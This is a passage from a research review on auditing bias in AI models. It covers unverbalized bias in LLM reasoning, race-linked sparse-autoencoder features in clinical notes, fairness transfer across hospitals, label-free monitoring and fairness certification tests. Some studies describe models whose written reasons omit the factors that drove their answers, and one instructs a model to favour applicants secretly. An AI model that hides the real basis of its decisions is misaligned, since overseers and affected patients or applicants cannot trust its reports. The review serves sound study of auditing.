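How often the reasoning cites a factor also depends on the task. In the hiring task, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. In the loan task, good English had a much smaller effect (see the table), and the reasoning hardly ever cited it.

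To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. In the six cases it missed, the model that checked the reasoning wrongly classified the reasoning as citing the factor. Finding no unverbalized bias therefore doesn't rule one out, especially since the search can test only the factors that a model suggested.

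### Bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer

A model's reasoning can also contain a stereotype that its answer doesn't reflect, or the reverse. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in the reasoning and in the answers separately, in five small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It used BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people of different races or sexes and asks which of them did something. In one version the text doesn't say, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information. In the other, the text gives the answer.

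A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased. The researchers counted an answer as biased if it was wrong. They then calculated the correlation between the two labels for each model and each of 11 kinds of bias. Most correlations were positive, and all were below 0.6. Those for age, nationality and socioeconomic status ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models with biased answers don't always have biased reasoning. That is probably right, but the correlations may understate how closely the two are related. A wrong answer that contradicts the stereotype still counts as biased. Correlations between two yes-or-no labels also cannot reach 1 when one label is more common than the other. If 10% of the reasoning were biased and 30% of the answers were wrong, the correlation could not exceed 0.51, even if every piece of biased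 reasoning led to a wrong answer.

A second experiment shows that the reasoning can influence the answer. Adding unbiased reasoning from the same model to the prompt generally made the answers less biased, and adding biased reasoning made them more biased. Unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less. Even when the written reasoning affects the answer, it can still leave out other factors that also affected it.

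### A feature linked to race in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) changed values inside two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, instead of editing the input. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a language model's internal values from a long list of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given text (*SteerRM*, 2026). Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of a particular illness.

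Ahsan and Wallace ran hospital discharge notes through the models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The best single feature predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. In both models, this feature was active on phrases such as "African American" and on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

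They then strengthened the feature while the models read 500 short accounts of hospital stays. They asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, with instructions to state the patient's race first, then answer yes or no and give reasons. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature linked to White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

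The smaller model stated that the patient was Black in every response, and the larger one in 78%. Yet when the researchers searched the reasons for words such as "Black", "African" and "racial", they found none. In one example, the smaller model first answered no because nothing in the note suggested a risk. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model labelled the patient African American, answered yes and cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A clinician reading this response would see the patient's race at the top but no sign that it had affected the prediction.

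The large increases don't show how much race affects these models in ordinary use, because the researchers strengthened the feature artificially. The feature was also active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it may have introduced the idea of violence directly, as well as changing the patient's apparent race. The reasons still omitted whatever had changed the answer, but "race" may be too narrow a name for it. Because the models gave their reasons after the answer, the result doesn't show what reasoning written beforehand would contain.

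### Trying to remove the bias

If a feature reveals a racial association, setting it to zero might remove the association. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, asking the models to invent patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Before | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature set to zero |
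|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting the feature to zero reduced the share more than the instruction did. Shares of 85% to 99% are clearly exaggerated, but a lower share isn't always more accurate, because pregnancy-related high blood pressure and fibroids are more common among Black women.

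The method had much less effect on realistic tasks. The models either looked for evidence of the same conditions in hospital notes or decided whether to give pain medication to patients in Q-Pain, a set of written cases. The researchers changed only the patient's stated race and measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" over "no". They found small but statistically significant racial differences in all five combinations of model and task. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

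When Ahsan and Wallace set every race-related feature they had found to zero, the racial difference stayed the same in three of the five combinations and shrank slightly in the other two. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected. They suggest that in complex tasks, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, removing it could also remove information that the model needs. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal values in a different way, also reduced but did not eliminate errors from misleading features in clinical texts.

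### Are the decisions still biased?

The experiments by Rajwal and colleagues and by Ahsan and Wallace mainly used small models from 2024. The loan study used larger models from 2025, but these are also well behind the leading models of late 2026. Newer models could have smaller biases, so there would be less bias missing from their written reasons.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found little sign of bias in a large test of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. The models assessed the Q-Pain cases and six new ones, with each patient presented as a man or a woman of one of four races. Some versions stated the patient's identity and others gave only a name. The main analysis compared each patient to a White man with the same case, and none of its 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference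 after correction for the number of tests. All the differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

The results for opioids were less precise. In the first part of the study, which tested four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so an effect as small as the 3.7 points for religion in the loan study could easily have gone unnoticed. The choice of model or setting affected the results far more than the choice of patient. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses with one setup and 93% with another.

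In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence giving the patient's age, race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and 20.3% of the answers from six models changed. This figure is much less reassuring, but it includes answers that would have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again. Young and Matthews cite an earlier study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of exact repeats, and in 17.9% of repeats involving decisions about controlled drugs. McNemar's test largely avoids this problem because random changes tend to cancel out, whereas a simple count adds them up.

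The added sentence could also conflict with the question. If the original didn't give an age, the software used 45, even when the patient was a newborn. Purkayastha and colleagues therefore call their method a stress test. They measured changes in the explanations separately from changes in the answers, and the two did not always occur together. For one question, MedGemma 27B gave the same answer for all six combinations of race and sex, but its explanations varied.

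### Do the reasons follow the case?

If a model gives the same reasons when a patient's sex or race changes, it may have ignored the change. Or its reasons may depend little on the details of the case, much as an edge detector produces similar maps whatever a model has learned.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second problem. They edited medical questions by swapping the patient's age or sex, reversing a finding or changing its severity. For 72.9% of these edits, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. In one example, they changed a question about acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, and Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute one.

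The 72.9% includes cases in which leaving out the detail was reasonable. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so many of the edits may not have mattered. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which Xu and colleagues deleted or corrupted parts of the reasoning and accuracy hardly changed. On the stereotype questions, by contrast, changing the reasoning did change the answers. A likely explanation is that a model can often recall the answer to an exam question without working it out.

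A model's explanation can be inaccurate even when its answer is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) also used 150 medical exam questions and found that explanations often had lower fidelity when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

Explanations can differ between groups even when the decision is fixed. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models a decision, such as a rejected job application, and asked them to justify it for people with different names or descriptions. The justifications differed by 30 words on average, and all eight measures of length, tone and style showed significant differences. However, the tests checked only whether the absolute differences were greater than zero, which would be true of almost any two different texts. Comparing explanations for two names from the same demographic group would be a useful control.

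### Choosing what to test

An auditor who can't test every possible factor might start with those the model reports as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of the risk. In a question about a job interview, John did well on the maths problems and Helen did badly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that John was good at maths. Tests showed that the answer depended on gender, among other factors, but the model's report gave gender an importance of zero. An audit that tested factors in proportion to their reported importance could have missed gender's effect. The paper recommends giving every identity factor a minimum chance of being tested, whatever the model reports.

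An auditor might find further factors to test by looking inside the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared models' internal values with their outputs and concluded that tests of outputs underestimate the demographic associations models encode. But as with race in X-rays, the auditor would still need paired inputs to find out whether a model uses such an association in its decisions.

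## What happens to explanations and error gaps when the population changes?

A hospital that buys a screening model rarely has the same patients, scanners and diagnostic habits as the hospitals where the developers tested it. Any such difference is a population shift. A shift can change a model's explanations, its error rates, both or neither, depending on what differs.

### Three kinds of shift

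The first two kinds below are the covariate shift and label shift that Pfohl and colleagues describe, but between two sites instead of two groups.

- **Input shift:** the images or patient data differ, but the same input implies the same risk.
- **Prevalence shift:** the disease becomes more or less common, but diseased and healthy patients each look the same as before.
- **Concept shift:** the inputs have the same distribution, but the same input now implies a different probability of disease. This happens, for example, when clinicians adopt a new definition of the disease.

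The table shows the effect of each kind of shift within the groups it changes, assuming that the model, its threshold and the attribution method stay the same and that the contributions add up to the score, as Shapley values do.

| Shift | Distribution of contributions | Gap in sensitivity between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Input | May change | May change |
| Prevalence | Must change, unless the model scores diseased and healthy patients alike | Cannot change |
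| Concept | Cannot change | May change |

An input shift changes the contributions only if the model relies on what changed. If a new hospital prints a different label on its images and the model ignores labels, the contributions and errors stay the same. If patients in one group have fainter lesions at the new hospital, the contributions shrink and the model misses more disease in that group.

When prevalence shifts, the mix of high-scoring diseased patients and low-scoring healthy ones changes. This changes the distribution of scores, so the distribution of the contributions that add up to them must change too. Sensitivity stays the same, but other measures can diverge between groups. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in two groups, and 40% of each group has the disease. About 91% of the patients it flags are then diseased. If prevalence falls to 10% in one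 group at a new hospital, only 64% of the flagged patients in that group are diseased.

Concept shift is the most dangerous kind of shift for an audit based on explanations, because attribution methods don't use the true labels. Suppose a model detects 32 of 40 diseased patients in each of two groups. At a second hospital, the images are identical, but ten more of the unflagged patients in one group have the disease. The model's sensitivity in that group falls from 80% to 64%, but the attribution maps stay the same.

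### A new scanner

Real changes often combine these kinds. Suppose the scores of diseased patients follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the threshold is 1. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, sensitivity in each group is

Φ(1.5 − 1) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69

One group's hospital then installs a scanner that makes lesions look fainter, and the mean score of its diseased patients falls to 0.9. Sensitivity in that group becomes

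Φ(0.9 − 1) = Φ(−0.1) = 0.46

The model, the threshold and the patients are the same as before, but a gap of 23 points has opened.

If the new scanner weakens every contribution by 40%, the rescaled attribution maps stay the same. A measure of explanation consistency that uses rescaled maps would therefore not detect the drop, although it would be visible in the contributions before rescaling.

If healthy patients' scores also fall by 0.6, a threshold of 0.4 for images from the new scanner would restore the original error rates, but the hospital would first have to notice the problem. A lesion that looks faint on the new scanner may have looked obvious on the old one, so the same image can imply a higher probability of disease than it used to, which means the change is not a pure input shift.

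*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that its brain-imaging model performed about equally well across age, sex and racial groups in most tests. The main differences were between scanner manufacturers, on two types of MRI scan. Most of the training data came from Siemens machines. Differences between scanners could produce a demographic gap if one group mostly attends hospitals that use makes that were less common in the training data.

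### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, tested whether models with small error gaps at one hospital also have small gaps elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-CXR collection) and tested them on five other collections, two from the US National Institutes of Health and one each from Stanford, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam.

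Each model made one of four predictions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or "no finding". A missed diagnosis is a false negative for the three diseases but a false positive for "no finding", because a positive prediction there means that the patient is healthy. In every task, the researchers compared the rate of missed diagnoses between groups.

They compared ordinary training with five corrections:

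- ReSample and GroupDRO give more weight to some groups during training, to compensate for small numbers or poor results.
- DANN and CDANN discourage the model from encoding the patient's group, much as Haupt and colleagues did with their pneumonia model.
- MA averages the model's weights over the course of training, which is a general way to make models more robust.

On new images from Boston, a model trained the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had an error gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 or over. Two correction methods, GroupDRO and DANN, could close this gap with little change in AUC. However, among models predicting "no finding", those with a smaller gap in missed diagnoses between age groups tended to have a larger gap in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85.

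Models that ranked patients well in Boston, as measured by AUC, generally did so at the other hospitals, but a model's error gap in Boston often didn't predict its gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two gaps for 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute. It was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three more. The reported extremes were 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, and −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. In the five negative cases, a hospital that chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston would have tended to get a larger gap than necessary.

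There is less evidence on race than the number of datasets suggests, because only the Boston and Stanford datasets record patients' race. Every test of whether a racial gap carried over from Boston to another hospital therefore relied on Stanford alone.

### Which group got worse

A change in a gap can come from either group. Yang and colleagues separate the two contributions with an identity, which for women and men is

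new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

They apply it to a "no finding" model trained at Stanford and used in Boston. At Stanford, the false-positive rate was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Boston it was 3.2 points higher for women. The rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men, so the model missed more disease in both sexes but much more in women. (The rounded figures give a new gap of 3.0 rather than 3.2.)

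The calculation shows which group the shift harmed more, but not why. It also requires true labels for each group at the new hospital, and anyone who has those labels can measure the new gap directly.

### Choosing a model for an unfamiliar hospital

Yang and colleagues also asked how to choose a model when the only data come from the first hospital. They excluded models with a clearly lower AUC and compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average at the new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes this information, had the smallest average gap.

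The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for one of these comparisons, which greatly overstates the evidence. A rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce a value that small. The researchers probably applied the test to the 1,000 random resamples they used for their confidence intervals. Drawing more resamples would shrink the p-value without adding any hospitals.

In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept a large pretrained model called Rad-DINO fixed and trained small add-on networks to recognize eight findings. Add-ons that used only Rad-DINO's early layers encoded race least, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 for those that included later layers. Yet their performance gaps between subgroups were among the largest.

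This result is evidence against using the encoding of race as a substitute for measuring errors, and it fits the earlier distinction between encoding race and using it. It doesn't refute the finding about new hospitals, because Gupta and colleagues tested only on images from the Boston collection. They also compared AUCs, while Yang and colleagues compared missed diagnoses at a threshold.

### Conditions under which a gap carries over

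Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions that guarantee an unchanged gap at a new site:

- A gap in demographic parity stays the same if, within each group, the inputs have the same distribution at both sites.
- A gap in equalized odds stays the same if, within each group, diseased patients' inputs have the same distribution at both sites, and so do healthy patients' inputs.

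A pure prevalence shift meets the second condition but not the first, so a model could keep equal error rates across groups at a new hospital while the shares of patients it flags in each group become more different.

Neither condition held in their study of skin disease. They trained a model on photographs from 17 clinics in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on the US data and 12.86 points on the Colombian data. An auditor who had seen only the US results could reasonably have called the model fair.

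To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues compared the two datasets one variable at a time. Before each comparison, they reweighted the patients to balance whatever influences that variable. For instance, they compared how common each skin condition was among people of similar age and sex. They found differences at every step:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40.
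- After adjustment for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories were significantly more or less common.
- The images differed even after adjustment for age, sex and diagnosis. Among older women with one common diagnosis, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States.

The researchers call this a compound shift. They warn that many methods for keeping a model fair at a new site assume a simpler kind of shift, so a developer could correct for the wrong problem.

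Their second example shows that a gap can stay the same size while the disadvantaged group changes. They trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among those with the least accurate predictions in the general units and among those with the most accurate predictions in the cardiac units. An audit that reported only the size of the largest gap would not have shown this change.

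### More recent tests at new sites

For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven kinds of network on each of four chest X-ray collections and tested each trained network on the other three. They chose thresholds on the original collection and left them unchanged, as many hospitals would. In most of the external tests, the models flagged nearly everyone. A ResNet-50 trained on the NIH collection had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 76% on its own test images, averaged over six labels. On the Boston images, its sensitivity was 99.9% and its specificity was 0.1%.

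A new threshold would help in some of these cases but not in others. Models trained on the Spanish collection could still rank patients in the NIH images fairly well, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.83, although their specificity had fallen to 37% or less. Models trained on the Boston images had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58 at Stanford, which is too close to chance for a new threshold to help.

A collapse like this can make a model look fairer. If the model flags 99.9% of images, its sensitivity is close to 100% in every large group, so the sensitivity gap between those groups nearly disappears. A hospital that tracked only this gap would see an improvement even though the model had become useless. Rafferty and Rajan also report worse results for under-represented age and sex groups.

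Training can improve transfer to a new population. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained a classifier on real Stanford X-rays plus artificial ones, with demographic groups equally represented among the artificial images. On the NIH collection, which the classifier had not seen, the performance gap was 44.6% smaller and overall performance was 5.2% better than with standard training. The X-ray result comes from a single pair of sites, so it doesn't predict the gap at a third hospital.

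Gaps can also change over time at the same site. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models on almost 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. Differences in performance between Black and White patients and between women and men changed over those years, which the researchers call fairness drift.

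Davis and colleagues also tested a common remedy, recalibrating a model when its probabilities become less accurate for the population as a whole. Over the ten years, software recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. While gaps were changing, the updates sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gaps. One likely reason is that men made up about nine in ten cases, so an adjustment for the whole population mostly fits men.

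Recalibration adjusts the probabilities after the model has calculated them. An auditor who explained only the underlying model would therefore see the same explanations before and after recalibration, even if it had widened the error gap between groups.

### Monitoring contributions without labels

Hospitals may wait months to learn which patients had the disease, and they may never find out about those the model wrongly cleared. A method that gives early warning without these labels would be valuable. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) makes the best case for using explanations this way. Mougan Navarro is also the lead author of the paper on equal treatment.

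The monitor works like that paper's inspector, except that its classifier is trained to distinguish new patients from the original population rather than one demographic group from another. An AUC above 0.5 indicates what the thesis calls an explanation shift, and the classifier's weights show which features' contributions have changed most.

Monitoring contributions has two advantages over monitoring inputs. It can detect a change in how features occur together, and it isn't affected by changes in features the model doesn't use. Unlike monitoring outputs, it can also detect changes that cancel out in the total. Mougan Navarro demonstrated all three advantages with artificial data, using 50,000 examples from each population.

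| What changed | Inputs, one feature at a time | Outputs | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features became slightly correlated, in a model of their product | No change found | Not reported | Change found |
| A feature unrelated to the outcome shifted | Change found | No change found | No change found |
| Two features swapped ranges, in a model of their sum | Changed by design | No change found | Change found |

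In the first row, the correlation rose from 0 to only 0.2. Each feature's own distribution stayed the same, so a hospital that checked averages such as age and blood pressure would not have noticed the change.

The advantage was smaller in tests where the shift grew gradually. Mougan Navarro increased the correlation between two features step by step and measured how strongly each monitor's signal correlated with the size of the shift. The result was 0.99 for contributions, 0.97 and 0.96 for the best two methods based on outputs, and 0.18 and 0.01 for two methods based on inputs.

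In a second test, with US income data, people from a racial group absent from the training data made up a growing share of new cases. Contributions scored 0.98, but a simple test of the inputs scored 0.99. Contributions therefore clearly outperform inputs when the relations between features change, but only slightly outperform the best monitors of outputs. These scores measure how steadily a signal rises with the shift, not how early it warns of one or whether the model has become less accurate.

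The diagnostic information may be more useful than the extra sensitivity, because it shows an auditor which feature to investigate first. When Mougan Navarro trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to other parts of the United States in 2018, the features' contributions to its predictions differed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth.

All these tests used tabular data, and the thesis leaves open whether the method can be used on images. In a table, each Shapley value refers to the same feature for every patient, such as age or blood sugar, but the same square of an attribution map can contain a lesion in one patient and a healthy vessel in another. If a hospital also rescaled the maps, the monitor would miss changes in attribution strength like those in the scanner example.

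### Why an alarm does not measure a gap

In the third row of the table, the monitor raised an alarm even though the model was as accurate as before. The model's predictions and the true values were both still the sum of the two features.

An alarm can also be largest when the error gap is smallest. If the new scanner lowers only one group's mean score from 1.5 to 0.9, sensitivity differs by 23 points. If it lowers both groups' scores by the same amount, the monitor has more evidence of a shift because more contributions change, but sensitivity is 46% in both groups, so there is no gap. The alarm is still useful because the model has become worse for both groups, but its size doesn't show whether the harm is unequal.

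The absence of an alarm is no more informative about an error gap than an alarm is. Mougan Navarro points out that the monitor cannot detect concept shift without labels from the new population. With those labels, one could train a second model and compare its contributions with those of the first, but one could also use them to count errors directly.

A harmful shift in a small group can also go almost unnoticed. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients and its contributions change so completely that the monitor can always distinguish old from new. If the other 95% of patients are unchanged, the AUC for the whole population cannot exceed 0.55, which could easily be mistaken for chance with a few hundred patients. A separate monitor for each group would detect the shift, with an AUC of 1 for the affected group, but it would not show whether the model now misses more or less disease in that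 group.

### Monitoring retinal images directly

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) study how well distribution shift can be detected without explanations or labels. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from several hospitals. Their screening model detected 79% of patients of Indian origin who needed referral but only 54% of White patients who did. Mild retinopathy doesn't count as disease in this test, so differences in the share of mild cases can't explain the gap.

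They simulated changes in the population and trained a network to distinguish the old images from the new. With 500 images from each population for training and another 500 for testing, the network always detected a change in image quality or in the presence of other eye diseases. It also always detected a change to exclusively White, African or Asian patients, with 500 training images or fewer. Changes in the proportion of women and men were much harder to detect, and even with 30,000 training images, it detected them only 79% of the time.

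These alarms also detect changes in the population rather than in the error gap. If a clinic's patients change from a mixture of ethnic groups to only Caucasian patients, the error rate within each group can stay the same. In the central retinal study, sensitivity was 59% for all patients and 54% for Caucasian patients, so the clinic should expect to miss more disease than the overall figure implies. An image monitor could detect the change in population, but the clinic would need labelled results for each group to estimate its new error rate.

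Koch and colleagues did not compare their method with attribution maps, so it is unknown whether monitoring those maps would detect harmful changes in retinal images sooner or raise fewer alarms about harmless ones.

### Tracking explanations and errors together

No study found so far has tracked explanation consistency and error rates for each demographic group across several sites. Djoumessi and Berens measured both, but only for ethnicity and on one dataset, and they call for tests on other datasets and attributes. Yang and colleagues measured error gaps at several hospitals but did not compare explanations. Mougan Navarro compared explanations across populations, but for a monitor that has no labels and so cannot count errors.

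The missing study would test one model with a fixed threshold at several hospitals. It would measure sensitivity and specificity for every group at each hospital and compare the groups' attribution maps, both rescaled and in their original units, with missed cases included. Researchers could then test whether a fall in the maps' consistency at a new site accompanies a wider gap in error rates. The public chest X-ray collections already allow this for age and sex, but for race they allow only one comparison, between Boston and Stanford.

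## What can an audit based on explanations certify?

An auditor might use explanations to find a problem, suggest its cause, or certify its absence. Certifying means showing, with a stated error probability and for a stated population, that a performance gap is within a stated limit. Explanations can help find problems and suggest causes, but they can't certify that a gap is small.

One good example is enough to show that a model has a problem, but ordinary-looking maps are much weaker evidence that a model is sound. If a map highlights a hospital's label and covering the label changes the prediction, the auditor has found a shortcut, even if the search missed others.

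In *Auditing Fairness and Explainability in Chest X-Ray Image Classifiers*, Bel Bordes and Perotti (2024) rebuilt models from earlier research and found that detection rates varied between groups. For instance, the models detected fluid around the lungs less often in women and younger patients, and an enlarged heart less often in men and older patients. But the models' attribution maps matched boxes marking the disease about equally well in every group, so the maps would not have revealed these differences.

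That comparison had little statistical power. Only 984 images had boxes, and the researchers used just the 574 findings that the models detected correctly. Grad-CAM's accuracy also depended heavily on the disease. Its overlap with the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.56 for an enlarged heart and 0.02 for lung nodules. Bel Bordes and Perotti note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation, which makes it hard to compare groups.

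Suggesting a cause is riskier than finding a problem, because a wrong suggestion can look just like a right one. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records, so they knew the cause of every gap. They point out that a clean result can mean at least three things: there is no gap, the auditor examined the wrong features, or a group was too small for the test to detect anything.

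To look for causes, one part of their procedure replaces features that may stand in for a patient's group with values typical of another group, and records how much the prediction changes. It also measures how much the predictions disagree with the labels. It then attributes any material gap to the model or the labels, or reports that there is none.

With the right features, this diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases. With unrelated features, it failed to identify the model as the cause in all 48 cases where the model had caused the gap. It reported no material gap in 36 of them and attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12, with no sign that it had failed. The diagnostic could output only one cause, so when the model and the labels both contributed to the gap, it attributed the gap to the model in 21 cases and to the labels in 27.

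An auditor who measures attribution in a chosen region can miss a problem by choosing the wrong region. Any suggested cause therefore needs its own test, such as covering the suspected object and running the model again.

### Conditional invariance and the limits of output-only methods

Popoola and Sheppard give a formal definition of fair explanations, which they call conditional invariance. Patients with the same relevant features must have the same distribution of explanations in every group:

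P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation, X_rel is the set of features relevant to the task, A is the patient's group, and a and b are any two groups. X_rel excludes group membership and its proxies, such as a postal code that predicts race. Patients with the same relevant features may get different explanations because they differ in other ways, but their explanations must vary in the same way in every group.

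Djoumessi and Berens tested a rough version of this condition when they compared maps at the same grade of retinopathy. The test was rough because they compared averages instead of whole distributions, and because two patients with the same grade can have quite different lesions. The exact condition is hard to test on images because nobody has a list of the relevant features in a photograph, and a signal of race can be spread over the whole picture.

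Popoola and Sheppard then state the proposition that any explanation method using only a model's inputs and outputs will produce the same distribution of explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. They conclude that such methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Researchers have built models whose explanations look neutral even though their decisions are biased.

The proof shows that an output-only method must explain two models identically if they give the same output for every input it queries, even if they differ on other inputs. The proposition refers to all inputs, but the proof covers only the queried ones. A model with ten yes-or-no features has just 1,024 possible inputs, so an auditor could query them all and miss no differences, but nobody could query every possible photograph.

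The wording is also a problem because the definition applies to the explanations a method produces. If a method explains two models identically for every patient, either both models satisfy the definition or neither does. The proposition makes sense only if "fair" refers to how the models really reach their decisions, which the definition doesn't describe.

The proposition also requires that an explanation can be computed from the model's outputs alone, as SHAP and LIME explanations can. It does not cover either kind of map in the retinal study, because both use feature maps from inside the network.

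Popoola and Sheppard expect that auditors who can inspect a model's weights and training data can give stronger guarantees. They argue that even these auditors need causal assumptions, because each patient belongs to one group and nobody observes the explanation that patient would have received in another group. Paired inputs, like the edited loan applications, provide that comparison only if the edit changes nothing relevant except group membership.

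The proposition concerns explanations, not error rates. An auditor who has only a model's outputs and the patients' true diagnoses can still measure the model's sensitivity in each group. A model could also satisfy conditional invariance perfectly and yet miss more disease in one group, as in the earlier example of two groups with identical images but different diagnoses.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that a model may pass every audit based only on explanations and still be profoundly unfair. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum level of fairness, so their claim that these audits give a "lower bound" on fairness, though not a certificate, is too strong.

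### Tests that can certify a limit

To certify that a performance gap is within a tolerance, an auditor needs labelled cases from each group and a test of the gap against that tolerance. The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any gap could pass. One way to choose it is to count the extra errors a gap would cause. For example, suppose 10,000 people from one group attend screening and 20% have the disease. If the model's sensitivity is 5 percentage points lower for them than for the other group, it misses 100 more of their cases than it would at the other group's sensitivity.

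The choice of test determines whether a shortage of data counts for or against the model. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start by assuming that there is no gap and issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval for the gap includes zero. Small groups have wide intervals, so a model can earn this certificate because the auditor tested too few people.

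*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, allows for an acceptable gap. Its test assumes that the gap is within this tolerance and looks for strong evidence that it is larger, so the test can certify a violation. The paper also offers more sensitive versions for early warning, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. When any of these tests finds no violation, the gap may be within the tolerance, or there may be too little data to detect a larger one.

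*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. A company passes its equivalence test only if the data show that the gap is smaller. With a 5% error probability, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie inside the tolerance. The paper is about prices, but this is also the test that can certify a small gap in sensitivity.

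The table applies the logic of these tests to pairs of groups in the retinal study, with a tolerance of 5 points. The figures are approximate and were calculated as if every image came from a different patient.

| Groups compared | Gap in sensitivity (95% interval) | Test for no gap | Test for a violation | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian origin and Caucasian | 23 points (15 to 31) | Fails | Violation | Not certified |
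| African descent and Caucasian | 10 points (1 to 19) | Fails | No violation found | Not certified |
| Asian and African descent | 4 points (−7 to 15) | Passes | No violation found | Not certified |

The last row shows the danger of testing for no gap. The test would certify the model as fair for two groups whose sensitivities could differ by 15 points. None of the ten possible pairs of groups would pass the equivalence test. The first row, however, still shows a violation after a correction for choosing among ten pairs, with an interval from about 11 to 35 points.

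Searching many groups for violations requires a correction for multiple comparisons, since some violations would appear by chance. Certifying that every gap is within the tolerance doesn't require this correction, because every pair of groups has to pass, but it can be difficult to get enough data for all the pairs to pass at once.

### How many patients a certificate needs

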